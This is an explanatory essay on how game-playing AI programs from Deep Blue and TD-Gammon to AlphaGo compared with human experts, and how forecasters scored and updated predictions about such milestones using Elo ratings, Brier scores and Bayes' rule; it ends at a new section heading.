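# Whether learned AI systems surpass long-refined human expertise, and how forecasters have read such milestones

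## Comparing machines with experts, and learning from milestones

Learned systems are computer programs that get their skill mainly from training on data or experience, rather than from rules that people wrote. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared both learned and other programs with people in skills that experts have improved and taught for decades or centuries, such as Go, chess, mathematics, medical judgement and forecasting. Forecasters have tried to predict when programs would match people in these skills, and what would follow if they did.

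In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe human knowledge of the game as drawn from millions of games over thousands of years and distilled into "patterns, proverbs and books". Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used none of that knowledge. It started from the rules, trained by self-play (games against copies of itself), and won 100 games to 0 against the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

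So a machine could do without at least one large body of expert teaching. It is much less clear whether it could also do without medical training or the habits of working mathematicians. DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built the program, was hopeful. Its announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), named protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as problems where similar techniques might help. But much expert work lacks the exact rules and definite winners of Go. To decide how far one result in one game should shift expectations about other fields, a forecaster in 2017 first had to establish exactly what the program had surpassed.

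### What "better than experts" can mean

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists several meanings of "superhuman": better than the average person, the average expert, any person, or all of humanity together. The average person is a poor standard for long-refined skills, since most people cannot play Go, for example. More useful standards are the typical professional, the champion, the champion with a computer's help, and perfect play.

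Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, assign percentiles to the lower part of this range. Among adults who have the skill in question, a "Competent" system would rank at least at the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms every human. They place AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue at Virtuoso, and two other programs, AlphaZero and Stockfish, at Superhuman. AlphaGo and Deep Blue had each beaten a champion, but winning a match against one champion is a weaker feat than always outperforming everyone, and AlphaGo lost one of its five games to Lee.

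The computer tools that experts use keep improving, which complicates the comparison. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test may use AI. They give the example of self-driving cars, where the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call human performance a moving target for the same reason, so they fix the experts' technology at 2010. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology.

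Games allow a neater test, which a program passes once a champion who can consult it does no better than the program alone. The champion can always play the program's move, so the pair should do worse only if the champion wrongly overrules it. Genewein and colleagues consider a general version of this criterion under the name "human obsolescence" and decide against it, partly because even a system whose thinking people could not improve would still need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

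Perfect play is play that nobody could improve on, so it is an absolute standard rather than a comparison with an opponent. People can recognise it only in a solved game, one whose result under best play somebody has proved. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives Connect Four as a case where an evaluator can inspect the program itself and prove it optimal. Nobody has such a proof for chess or full-board Go. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers can play far better. The paper is right about how narrow the human range is, but its comparison with computers is also relative, and nobody knows how far the best programs fall short of perfect chess.

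Medicine and forecasting have no equivalent of a solved game, in which perfect play is known. The available evidence limits how often a doctor can be right, and usually nobody knows what that limit is.

### Ratings

Where opponents meet over a board, the Elo rating puts a number on the distance between them. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For player a with rating $R_a$ against player b with rating $R_b$,

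$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

If player a is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −400/400 = −1, ten to that power is 0.1, and a's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Equal ratings give 0.5. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so an 800-point gap gives about 0.99.

The ratings in Silver and colleagues allow a check of the formula. In a tournament with five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had learned partly from human games, reached 4,858. The 327-point gap implies an expected score of 0.87, or about 87 wins in 100 games. In a separate 100-game match at a much slower pace, AlphaGo Zero won 89. Chance alone would move such a total by three or four games, so the formula predicted the result well.

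In July 2015, more than 500 chess players had international ratings between 2500 and 2599, most of them grandmasters, while Carlsen was rated 2853. The Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.85 per game against a grandmaster rated 2550. The first two bars, typical professional and champion, may therefore be only about 300 points apart, and a program that is improving quickly can go from one to the other in a short time.

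Ratings are valid only within the pool of players who produced them, so a Go program's 5,185 and Carlsen's 2853 are not on a common scale. An expected score also doesn't show how many games were drawn. A score of 0.75 over four games can mean three wins and a loss, or two wins and two draws. Draws matter most among the strongest players, because in a game that ends level under best play, a perfect player scores only half against an opponent who also makes no mistakes. Two programs with nearly equal ratings may both be close to perfect, or they may share the same weaknesses.

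### Skill at a task, and breadth

A rating measures skill at only one game, however high it is. Chollet separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill across a range of tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has met before. He argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, experimenters can produce any level of skill at a chosen task, so that skill reveals little about what else the system could learn. A program can therefore become as strong as a grandmaster at chess without gaining abilities that apply to other tasks. Inferring general ability from skill is safer with people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a grandmaster must have learned it using general abilities that would have served for many other subjects.

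Exams raise the same difficulty. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, matched or beat typical human results on the US bar exam. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* warns against concluding that the model could practise law at that level. The exam is a fair guide to human candidates because people who pass it tend to have other abilities that it doesn't test, but nobody had shown that this was also true of language models.

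Researchers disagree about how to measure breadth. Morris and colleagues sort systems into "narrow" and "general", and require a general system to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that this makes breadth all-or-nothing, and proposed five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose reporting the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms in each faculty, which would show when a system is very strong in some and weak in others.

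Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues define their levels relative to people who already have the skill. A program could outscore 99% of the first group at medical diagnosis and still do worse than most doctors. A broad sample is suitable for studying breadth, but it provides very little evidence about whether machines have overtaken a tradition of experts.

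It also matters whether the breadth belongs to the finished program or to the method that produced it. Once trained, AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, but its training method could be applied more widely. Silver and colleagues give a short list of the Go knowledge that someone would have to replace to apply the method to another two-player game with alternating moves: the rules, the scoring, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries of the board. The method's breadth matters more for forecasts because other people can reuse the method.

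Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that breadth is the right aim. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem, and conclude that a system which concentrates its resources on a few tasks will beat one that spreads them across many. They also deny that human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. The theorem probably supports their conclusion less than they suggest, because it covers all conceivable problems, while the ones people care about are a small and related family, on which one system might do well throughout. Their position still matters for forecasts, because if specialized systems win, machines could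 overtake experts in one long-refined skill after another, each time with a different system, without a broadly capable machine ever appearing.

### Forecasts and their scores

A forecast of a milestone, a stated achievement whose date people can check, usually takes one of two forms. A forecaster may give the probability that the milestone will be reached by some date, such as 30% by 2030, or a median date, with the milestone equally likely to come before or after it. The median is only one point on a probability curve, so two people who both answer 2045 may still differ widely about the near future. One may give a 5% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other 25%.

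A group's median forecast is the middle answer. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2045, while the average is 2076. The median keeps one extreme answer from distorting the result, but it doesn't show how much the group disagrees.

An event that arrives before its median date does not by itself show that the forecaster was wrong, because half of all events should arrive early. If ten milestones out of ten arrive early, the forecast dates were probably too late. If the milestones were independent, the chance of this happening with accurate medians would be 1 in 1,024, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because a single cause, such as cheaper computing, can bring them all forward at once.

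The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.25.

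The 10% forecaster looks much worse on that single event but may still be the better of the two. If ten events are each given a 10% forecast and exactly one happens, the average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.09, against 0.25 for somebody who said 50% every time. Squaring the errors also means that forecasters have no reason to misstate what they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

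### How far a milestone should move a belief

A score looks back at a forecast. What to believe next is a matter for Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in odds. Take the hypothesis that within twenty years learned systems will outperform leading experts in most long-refined skills, and suppose that someone gives it 20%. (This number and the others below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.) The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. When a milestone occurs, the rule is

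$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{milestone if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{milestone if it is false})}$$

The likelihood ratio is the milestone's probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability otherwise. If those probabilities are 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3. Prior odds of 1 to 4 then become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

A milestone that almost everyone expected might have a 90% chance of being reached if the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so reaching the milestone raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.28 and the probability from 20% to only about 22%. A failure would be more informative, because its chances are 10% and 20%, which would halve the odds and lower the probability to about 11%.

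| Illustrative milestone | Chance if hypothesis true | Chance if false | Belief if it happens | Belief if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% | 11% |
| Widely expected | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% | 11% |

Surprise is a poor guide to the likelihood ratio. If an event has a 2% chance under both hypotheses, it is surprising when it happens, and a forecaster who said 2% receives a Brier score of 0.96. The belief still stays at 20%, because the event was equally likely either way. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about when an AI will win at Go and still have no reason to change their minds about AI in medicine.

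The two likelihoods depend mostly on how broadly the winning method applies. If a program wins through years of hand-crafting for one game, the win was about as likely in a world where other skills stay out of machines' reach as in one where they don't, so the ratio is close to 1. If it wins by a method that needs little besides the rules, the ratio depends on how many other skills offer a machine something like rules and a winner to learn from. Two people can agree on every fact about a match and still estimate the ratio differently.

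Successive milestones may not be independent evidence. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would turn odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. But if the second milestone is a chess win by the method that has already mastered Go, and both hypotheses made that win nearly certain after the first milestone, its ratio is close to 1. The probability should then stay near 43%, where the first milestone left it.

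## Board games before AlphaGo, 1957–2015

### Early forecasts about chess

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They also predicted that, within the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would become computer programs or "qualitative statements". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces much of the speech.

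Their confidence came from work on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing a solution. With J. C. Shaw they had written a program that used heuristics to prove mathematical theorems, and they thought human experts solved problems in much the same way. They could also cite a program that played decent checkers, one that designed small electric motors, and several that played rudimentary chess. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

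Simon's chess prediction took forty years to come true, rather than the ten he had forecast. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report from February 1996, he said he had expected computers to match people through selective search and had not foreseen that brute force would do it. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This was a generous assessment of the chess prediction.

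David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet against a similar forecast. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, he beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, in a friendly game, and McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500, more than half of Levy's annual salary. Levy had easily beaten a program a few weeks earlier, and in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) he recalls thinking that McCarthy "just doesn't realize how difficult it is to play chess". Donald Michie, the party's host, took half the bet. Others joined later, including Seymour Papert, who thought five years would be enough, and the stakes eventually reached £1,250.

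By 1973 Levy was even bolder. In a passage reprinted by the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he doubted that any program would earn the title of International Master, one rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and he said an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He cited "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades".

Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, 3½–1½. He made quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He lost only one game, in which he experimented with sharp tactics. His 70% score corresponds to an Elo gap of about 147 points, though Levy thought the true gap was at least 200. McCarthy paid without much regret, because he had expected an intelligent program to win, but the best programs of 1978 relied on brute force.

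Eleven years later Deep Thought, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0, the score he had predicted. The win McCarthy had expected in ten years took twenty-one, but Levy's longer forecast failed too. Levy was arguably right that chess programming had made little conceptual progress, though faster search and many small improvements were enough to beat him.

In 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program rose in a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress. The list covers programs on standard hardware, so it leaves out special machines like Deep Thought. Still, it suggests that a forecaster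 could have done well by extending the line rather than relying on theories of thought.

Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that any programs able to beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence". Hofstadter thought such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to discuss poetry. On this view, a computer champion would have been overwhelming evidence of general intelligence. Simon and Hofstadter disagreed about how soon a machine would win, but both expected the winner to think somewhat as people do.

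### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, having lost to him the year before. It relied on tree search, generating its possible moves from the current position, the replies to each, and so on. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line of play, based on factors such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The program then worked backwards through the tree, assuming each side would pick its best option at every turn.

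A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning eliminates most of the search. If the program already has one good move and finds a single reply that makes a second move worse than the first, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies.

Slides from Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, describe 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, which together examined an average of 200 million positions a second. The designers aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books, plus terms to cover the known weaknesses of computers.

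How much of the win came from speed and how much from knowledge? Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, give two different answers. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had expected Kasparov to win easily, credits "brute calculating ability", helped by Kasparov's poor preparation. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credit chess knowledge. They note that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since 1996. After pruning, it had about four or five moves to consider at each ply (one move by one side), so doubling the speed would have deepened the search by

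$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 4.5} \approx 0.46 \text{ ply}$$

That is too little to explain the change in its play that every grandmaster watching had noticed. Simon and Munakata think better evaluation made most of the difference, such as valuing a bishop according to how the pawns are arranged.

Simon had a stake in this conclusion because he had argued for knowledge and selectivity since the 1950s. The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the improvement between the two matches. Deep Blue still depended on a vast search, while Simon and Munakata estimated that a human player searches no more than about a thousand branches per move.

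Deep Blue's win was a poor test of learning because people had supplied its knowledge. Engineers chose what its evaluation would measure, with advice from grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, said that Deep Blue had no capacity for learning and could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" IBM would have needed different experts and a new evaluation to move to Go or medical diagnosis. The win therefore provided almost no evidence about whether learned systems would master other skills (a likelihood ratio near 1). Simon and Munakata concluded that human programming "cannot do the job" of supplying new patterns in complex fields, and that future systems would have to learn them.

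The match also did not establish a large margin. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to an advantage of about 58 Elo points, and Kasparov would have won the match by the same score if he had won one of the games he lost.

### Whether chess still counted as intelligence

Hofstadter gave up his prediction in February 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He now said music and literature were beyond such machines because they required a soul. In the same report, the philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or a tax return that got past the auditors.

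Kasparov had the opposite reaction. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called a pawn sacrifice from the same game "a wonderful and extremely human move".

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Hofstadter's 1979 book credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a well-known version of the complaint, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. But some of this revision is reasonable. Hofstadter had believed that champion chess needs general intelligence, and he was right to drop that belief when a plainly narrow machine began to play at that level. His decision to make music the new dividing line is harder to defend, because he relied on the same kind of intuition that had just failed him over chess.

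In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott disputes a different claim, that Deep Blue has no intelligence at all because it searches "blindly". He replies that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from unintelligent parts, such as neurons. He and Hofstadter both compare chess computers to aircraft but draw opposite conclusions. Hofstadter argues that a computer can bypass thought in chess just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings, while McDermott answers that the aircraft really does fly. He concludes that Deep Blue is "a little bit" intelligent and mainly lacks breadth.

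McDermott also admits that he forecast badly in 1996, when he told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. The error did not change his view of AI as a whole, where he still saw "no big breakthroughs on the horizon". This is consistent, since he had been wrong about the date and not about what kind of machine would win. He treated neural networks as just one more promising technique that "appears to work some of the time".

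### TD-Gammon

By then a neural network had been playing backgammon at close to world-champion level for several years. An earlier program, Hans Berliner's BKG 9.8, had beaten the new world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in 1979. In his account in *Backgammon AI*, Berliner calls this the first time a machine defeated a world champion in any recognised intellectual activity. But the match was only to seven points, and luck with the dice can decide a match that short. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players, so it was probably a much weaker player than Villa.

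In backgammon, two players race their checkers in opposite directions along a track, and a player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains why deep search, the approach Deep Blue used in chess, would not have worked. Each turn has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves per roll, giving several hundred branches per ply, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A program therefore cannot look far ahead and must judge positions well.

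Gerald Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned to judge them from recorded expert games. TD-Gammon learned by self-play, with a method called temporal-difference learning:

1. The network takes in a position and estimates the chances of each possible result, including a "gammon", which counts double.
2. After a roll of the dice, the program scores the position that each legal move would produce and plays the best one. The same network plays both sides.
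3. The program compares its new estimate with the previous one. The new one is usually a little better informed, as it comes one roll and one move closer to the end, so the program treats the difference as an error in the old one.
4. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink that error. Estimates for earlier positions in the game get a smaller correction.
5. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of the new estimate.

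For a single output, the change in the weights $w$ at time $t$ is

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at time $t$, $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of each step, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ shows how to change the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the corrections fade for earlier positions. If White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the error is 0.10. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of the full correction, and the one before that gets 0.49.

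The network's weights started out random, so at first only the final results of games were informative. Those results improved its estimates for positions near the end of the game, which over many games improved its estimates for earlier positions. The first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, whereas people usually need 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network learned basic tactics such as hitting. After 200,000 games, it was as good as Neurogammon, although its only input was the number of checkers at each location.

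Tesauro added two kinds of help to the versions of TD-Gammon that played the experts. He gave them features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon to represent expert concepts, such as the strength of a blockade, and a standard formula for deciding when to double the stakes. TD-Gammon therefore used some human knowledge, but nobody showed it which moves were good.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
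|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players, including two former champions | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

The program got closer each time, but these totals are very noisy. Every game is won or lost by at least one point, so luck alone typically shifts a 40-game total by six points or more.

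TD-Gammon's effect on expert practice is better evidence. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This "slot" risks a hit in return for the chance to build a strong point quickly. TD-Gammon instead split its two rear checkers, using the 1 to move one of them from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout, in which the program played out the position after each play thousands of times with different dice, and the split did better. A few leading players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had almost vanished from tournament play.

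Using TD-Gammon's rollouts to confirm TD-Gammon's own preference is somewhat circular. But Tesauro reports that rollouts had proved reliable for most positions even when the program doing them played at only an intermediate level, and the tournament results were a separate check. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, studied dozens of the program's games and judged its positional sense "far better than mine". He still thought people were better in some technical positions where they could calculate the answer.

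Tesauro had doubts about whether self-play would work in chess and Go. Dice force a backgammon program to meet a wide range of positions, while a program learning a game without chance may keep repeating a narrow set of bad habits. Dice also make winning chances change smoothly from one position to the next, and simple rules such as "avoid leaving lone checkers" already produce decent play. Pollack and Blair's *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* added to the doubts. They trained a competitive network without temporal-difference learning, using simple hill-climbing in which altered versions of a champion network were tested against it. Since such a crude method worked, much of TD-Gammon's success may have come from features of backgammon rather than from its learning method. In the 1990s, these were good reasons for forecasters to update only modestly on TD-Gammon.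 AlphaGo Zero later showed that self-play could work in Go as well, which makes TD-Gammon look in hindsight like a better guide to the future than the far more famous Deep Blue.

### Checkers and perfect play

In checkers, the best human player had very little room left to improve. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses came in a 1992 match against Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta. Chinook combined deep search with a hand-built evaluation and a database of solved endgames. Tinsley still won the match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws, a score of about 53%, which corresponds to a gap of only 18 Elo points.

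Chinook took the title in 1994 without winning a game against Tinsley in their rematch. The first six games were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because he was ill. Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014), an extract from Wired magazine, says that Chinook "beat the top human" that year, which makes the result sound more decisive than it was.

In 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They built a database with the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, and searched from the opening position to positions in the database. The proof needed to cover only enough replies to show that each side can always avoid losing, rather than every legal position.

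The result helps explain why Tinsley and Chinook drew so many games. Tinsley's few losses do not prove that he played perfectly, since opponents may have missed some of his errors. But the checkers champion's play was probably close to perfect, which no one could say of Go champions, so a program that overtook him had little room left to improve.

### Go before 2015

After Deep Blue, Go became the new test. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* reports that critics considered chess relatively easy to crack, and quotes the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut, who told the New York Times in 1997: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat the programs of the day after a few months' practice. Others hoped that Go would force programmers to imitate human thought.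 In The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002), David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs, says that a strong Go program would teach us more about how to do this than a strong chess program would.

One obstacle in Go was the number of moves, around 250 in a typical position against about 35 in chess. Evaluating positions was probably a bigger obstacle. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on their surroundings. A group that looks safe may turn out fifty moves later to have been doomed all along. Programmers could not write rules that captured what strong players saw.

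From 2006, Go programs largely avoided the difficulty of judging unfinished positions by using Monte Carlo tree search. Because a finished game is easy to score, the program plays a position out to the end many times with random or nearly random moves, and counts the wins. If Black wins 620 of 1,000 playouts, the position gets a value of 0.62 for Black. Backgammon rollouts use the same idea, with the dice supplying the randomness.

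Random players make terrible mistakes, however, and a bad move can look good if it works whenever the opponent fails to see an obvious reply. The tree search corrects for this by giving more playouts to the better moves on both sides. In each round the program follows the most promising moves down the tree it has built so far, adds a new position, runs a playout from there, and updates the win counts along the path. A common rule for choosing which move to follow is to take the one with the highest value of

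$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of wins for move $i$ in $n_i$ tries, $N$ is the total number of tries from that position, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. Take $c = 1$, and suppose that one move has won 36 of 60 playouts and another 5 of 10. The first scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87 and the second 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15. The program tries the second move next, because ten playouts are too few to rule it out. As the results accumulate, the second term shrinks and the search concentrates on the moves that keep winning. The obvious reply soon gets most of the attention, and the bad move's win rate falls.

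This was a large and general advance. In August 2009 Fuego, another Alberta program, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small board, 9 lines by 9 instead of 19 by 19. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, by Schaeffer and two colleagues, says that Fuego "knew nothing about the game beyond the basic rules". Wei's *Notch one more for computers* describes how, in March 2013, the program Crazy Stone, with a handicap of four free stones, beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion. These programs needed far less human knowledge than Deep Blue, but their method did not learn as TD-Gammon had. It gathered new statistics for each position, so playing a thousand games would not have made it stronger.

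In the spring of 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and helped invent Monte Carlo tree search, told Wired that a computer might beat a top professional without a handicap in perhaps ten years, though he added that he did not like to make predictions. This seems to have been a common view. *Game over?* (Le Roux, 2016) also says that people had thought a win over a professional was about a decade away. AlphaGo won its first match against a professional in October 2015, less than two years after Coulom's estimate. Ten years was a sensible guess in 2014, because Go programs then evaluated positions by playing them out at random, and nobody had yet shown that a program could learn to evaluate them well without doing so.

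## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2015–2017

### How AlphaGo worked

By October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo could estimate who would win from an unfinished Go position without playing the game out. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained its neural networks in stages and then combined them in a tree search.

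AlphaGo's training began with 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online server where strong amateurs play. A 13-layer "policy network" took in each position and gave every legal move a probability, and training adjusted its weights to make the human player's move more likely. On new positions, its first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

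A network that copies people also copies their mistakes, so the researchers next trained a copy of the policy network to win games. It played against earlier versions of itself, chosen at random to keep it from merely learning to exploit its latest opponent. After each game, the researchers made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations for each move and the network did not look ahead.

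This stronger player then supplied the data for a "value network", which learned to predict the winner from a position. An earlier version, trained on complete human games, had memorized results because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but have the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

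The search grows a tree of positions, as earlier Monte Carlo programs did, but the networks now direct it. On the way down the tree, it still adds an exploration bonus to each move's average value, but the bonus is now larger for moves that the policy network thinks likely. AlphaGo evaluates each new position with the value network's estimate $v$ and with the result $z$ of one fast playout, and mixes the two:

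$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often. The version that gave equal weight to the value network and playouts ($\lambda$ = 0.5) won at least 95% of games against the other variants. Even without playouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every earlier Go program.

The search worked better with move probabilities from the network that imitated people than with those from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was stronger. The researchers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. So at this stage, human games were still useful to the finished program as well as to its training.

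### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9. They also played five informal games at a faster pace, which AlphaGo won 3–2, according to course notes from the University of Alberta.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* noted that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. A forecaster could have done well by extending such a trend in chess, but AlphaGo broke the trend in Go. The version that beat Fan had an Elo rating of 3,144, while Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, was at about 1,900 on the chart that Silver and Hassabis published. One amateur rank is worth roughly 230 points, so AlphaGo was more than five ranks ahead, or five years of progress at the old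 rate.

DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, along with a match in March against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Before the match, its researchers enlarged the networks and trained them for longer. They also retrained the value network on games that the whole program, including its search, had played against itself, and repeated this several times. The version that faced Lee was rated 3,739, which was 595 points higher than the version that had beaten Fan five months earlier. The Elo formula predicts that the newer version would win about 97% of games between the two.

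AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Its best-known move was move 37 of the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play at that stage. An Young-gil, a South Korean professional, called it "rare and intriguing", according to Scientific American's *AI versus AI*. Although AlphaGo started from human games, its search rule meant it could still play such a move. The policy network's bonus mainly directs the early tries and fades as the tries add up. If the positions that follow an unusual move keep scoring well, their average value outweighs the bonus.

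Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that Lee won the fourth game after a surprising 78th move, to which AlphaGo replied with a mistake. AlphaGo also made a serious early error in the last game but recovered to win, according to Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind wins final Go match* (2016).

### What forecasters expected of the Lee match

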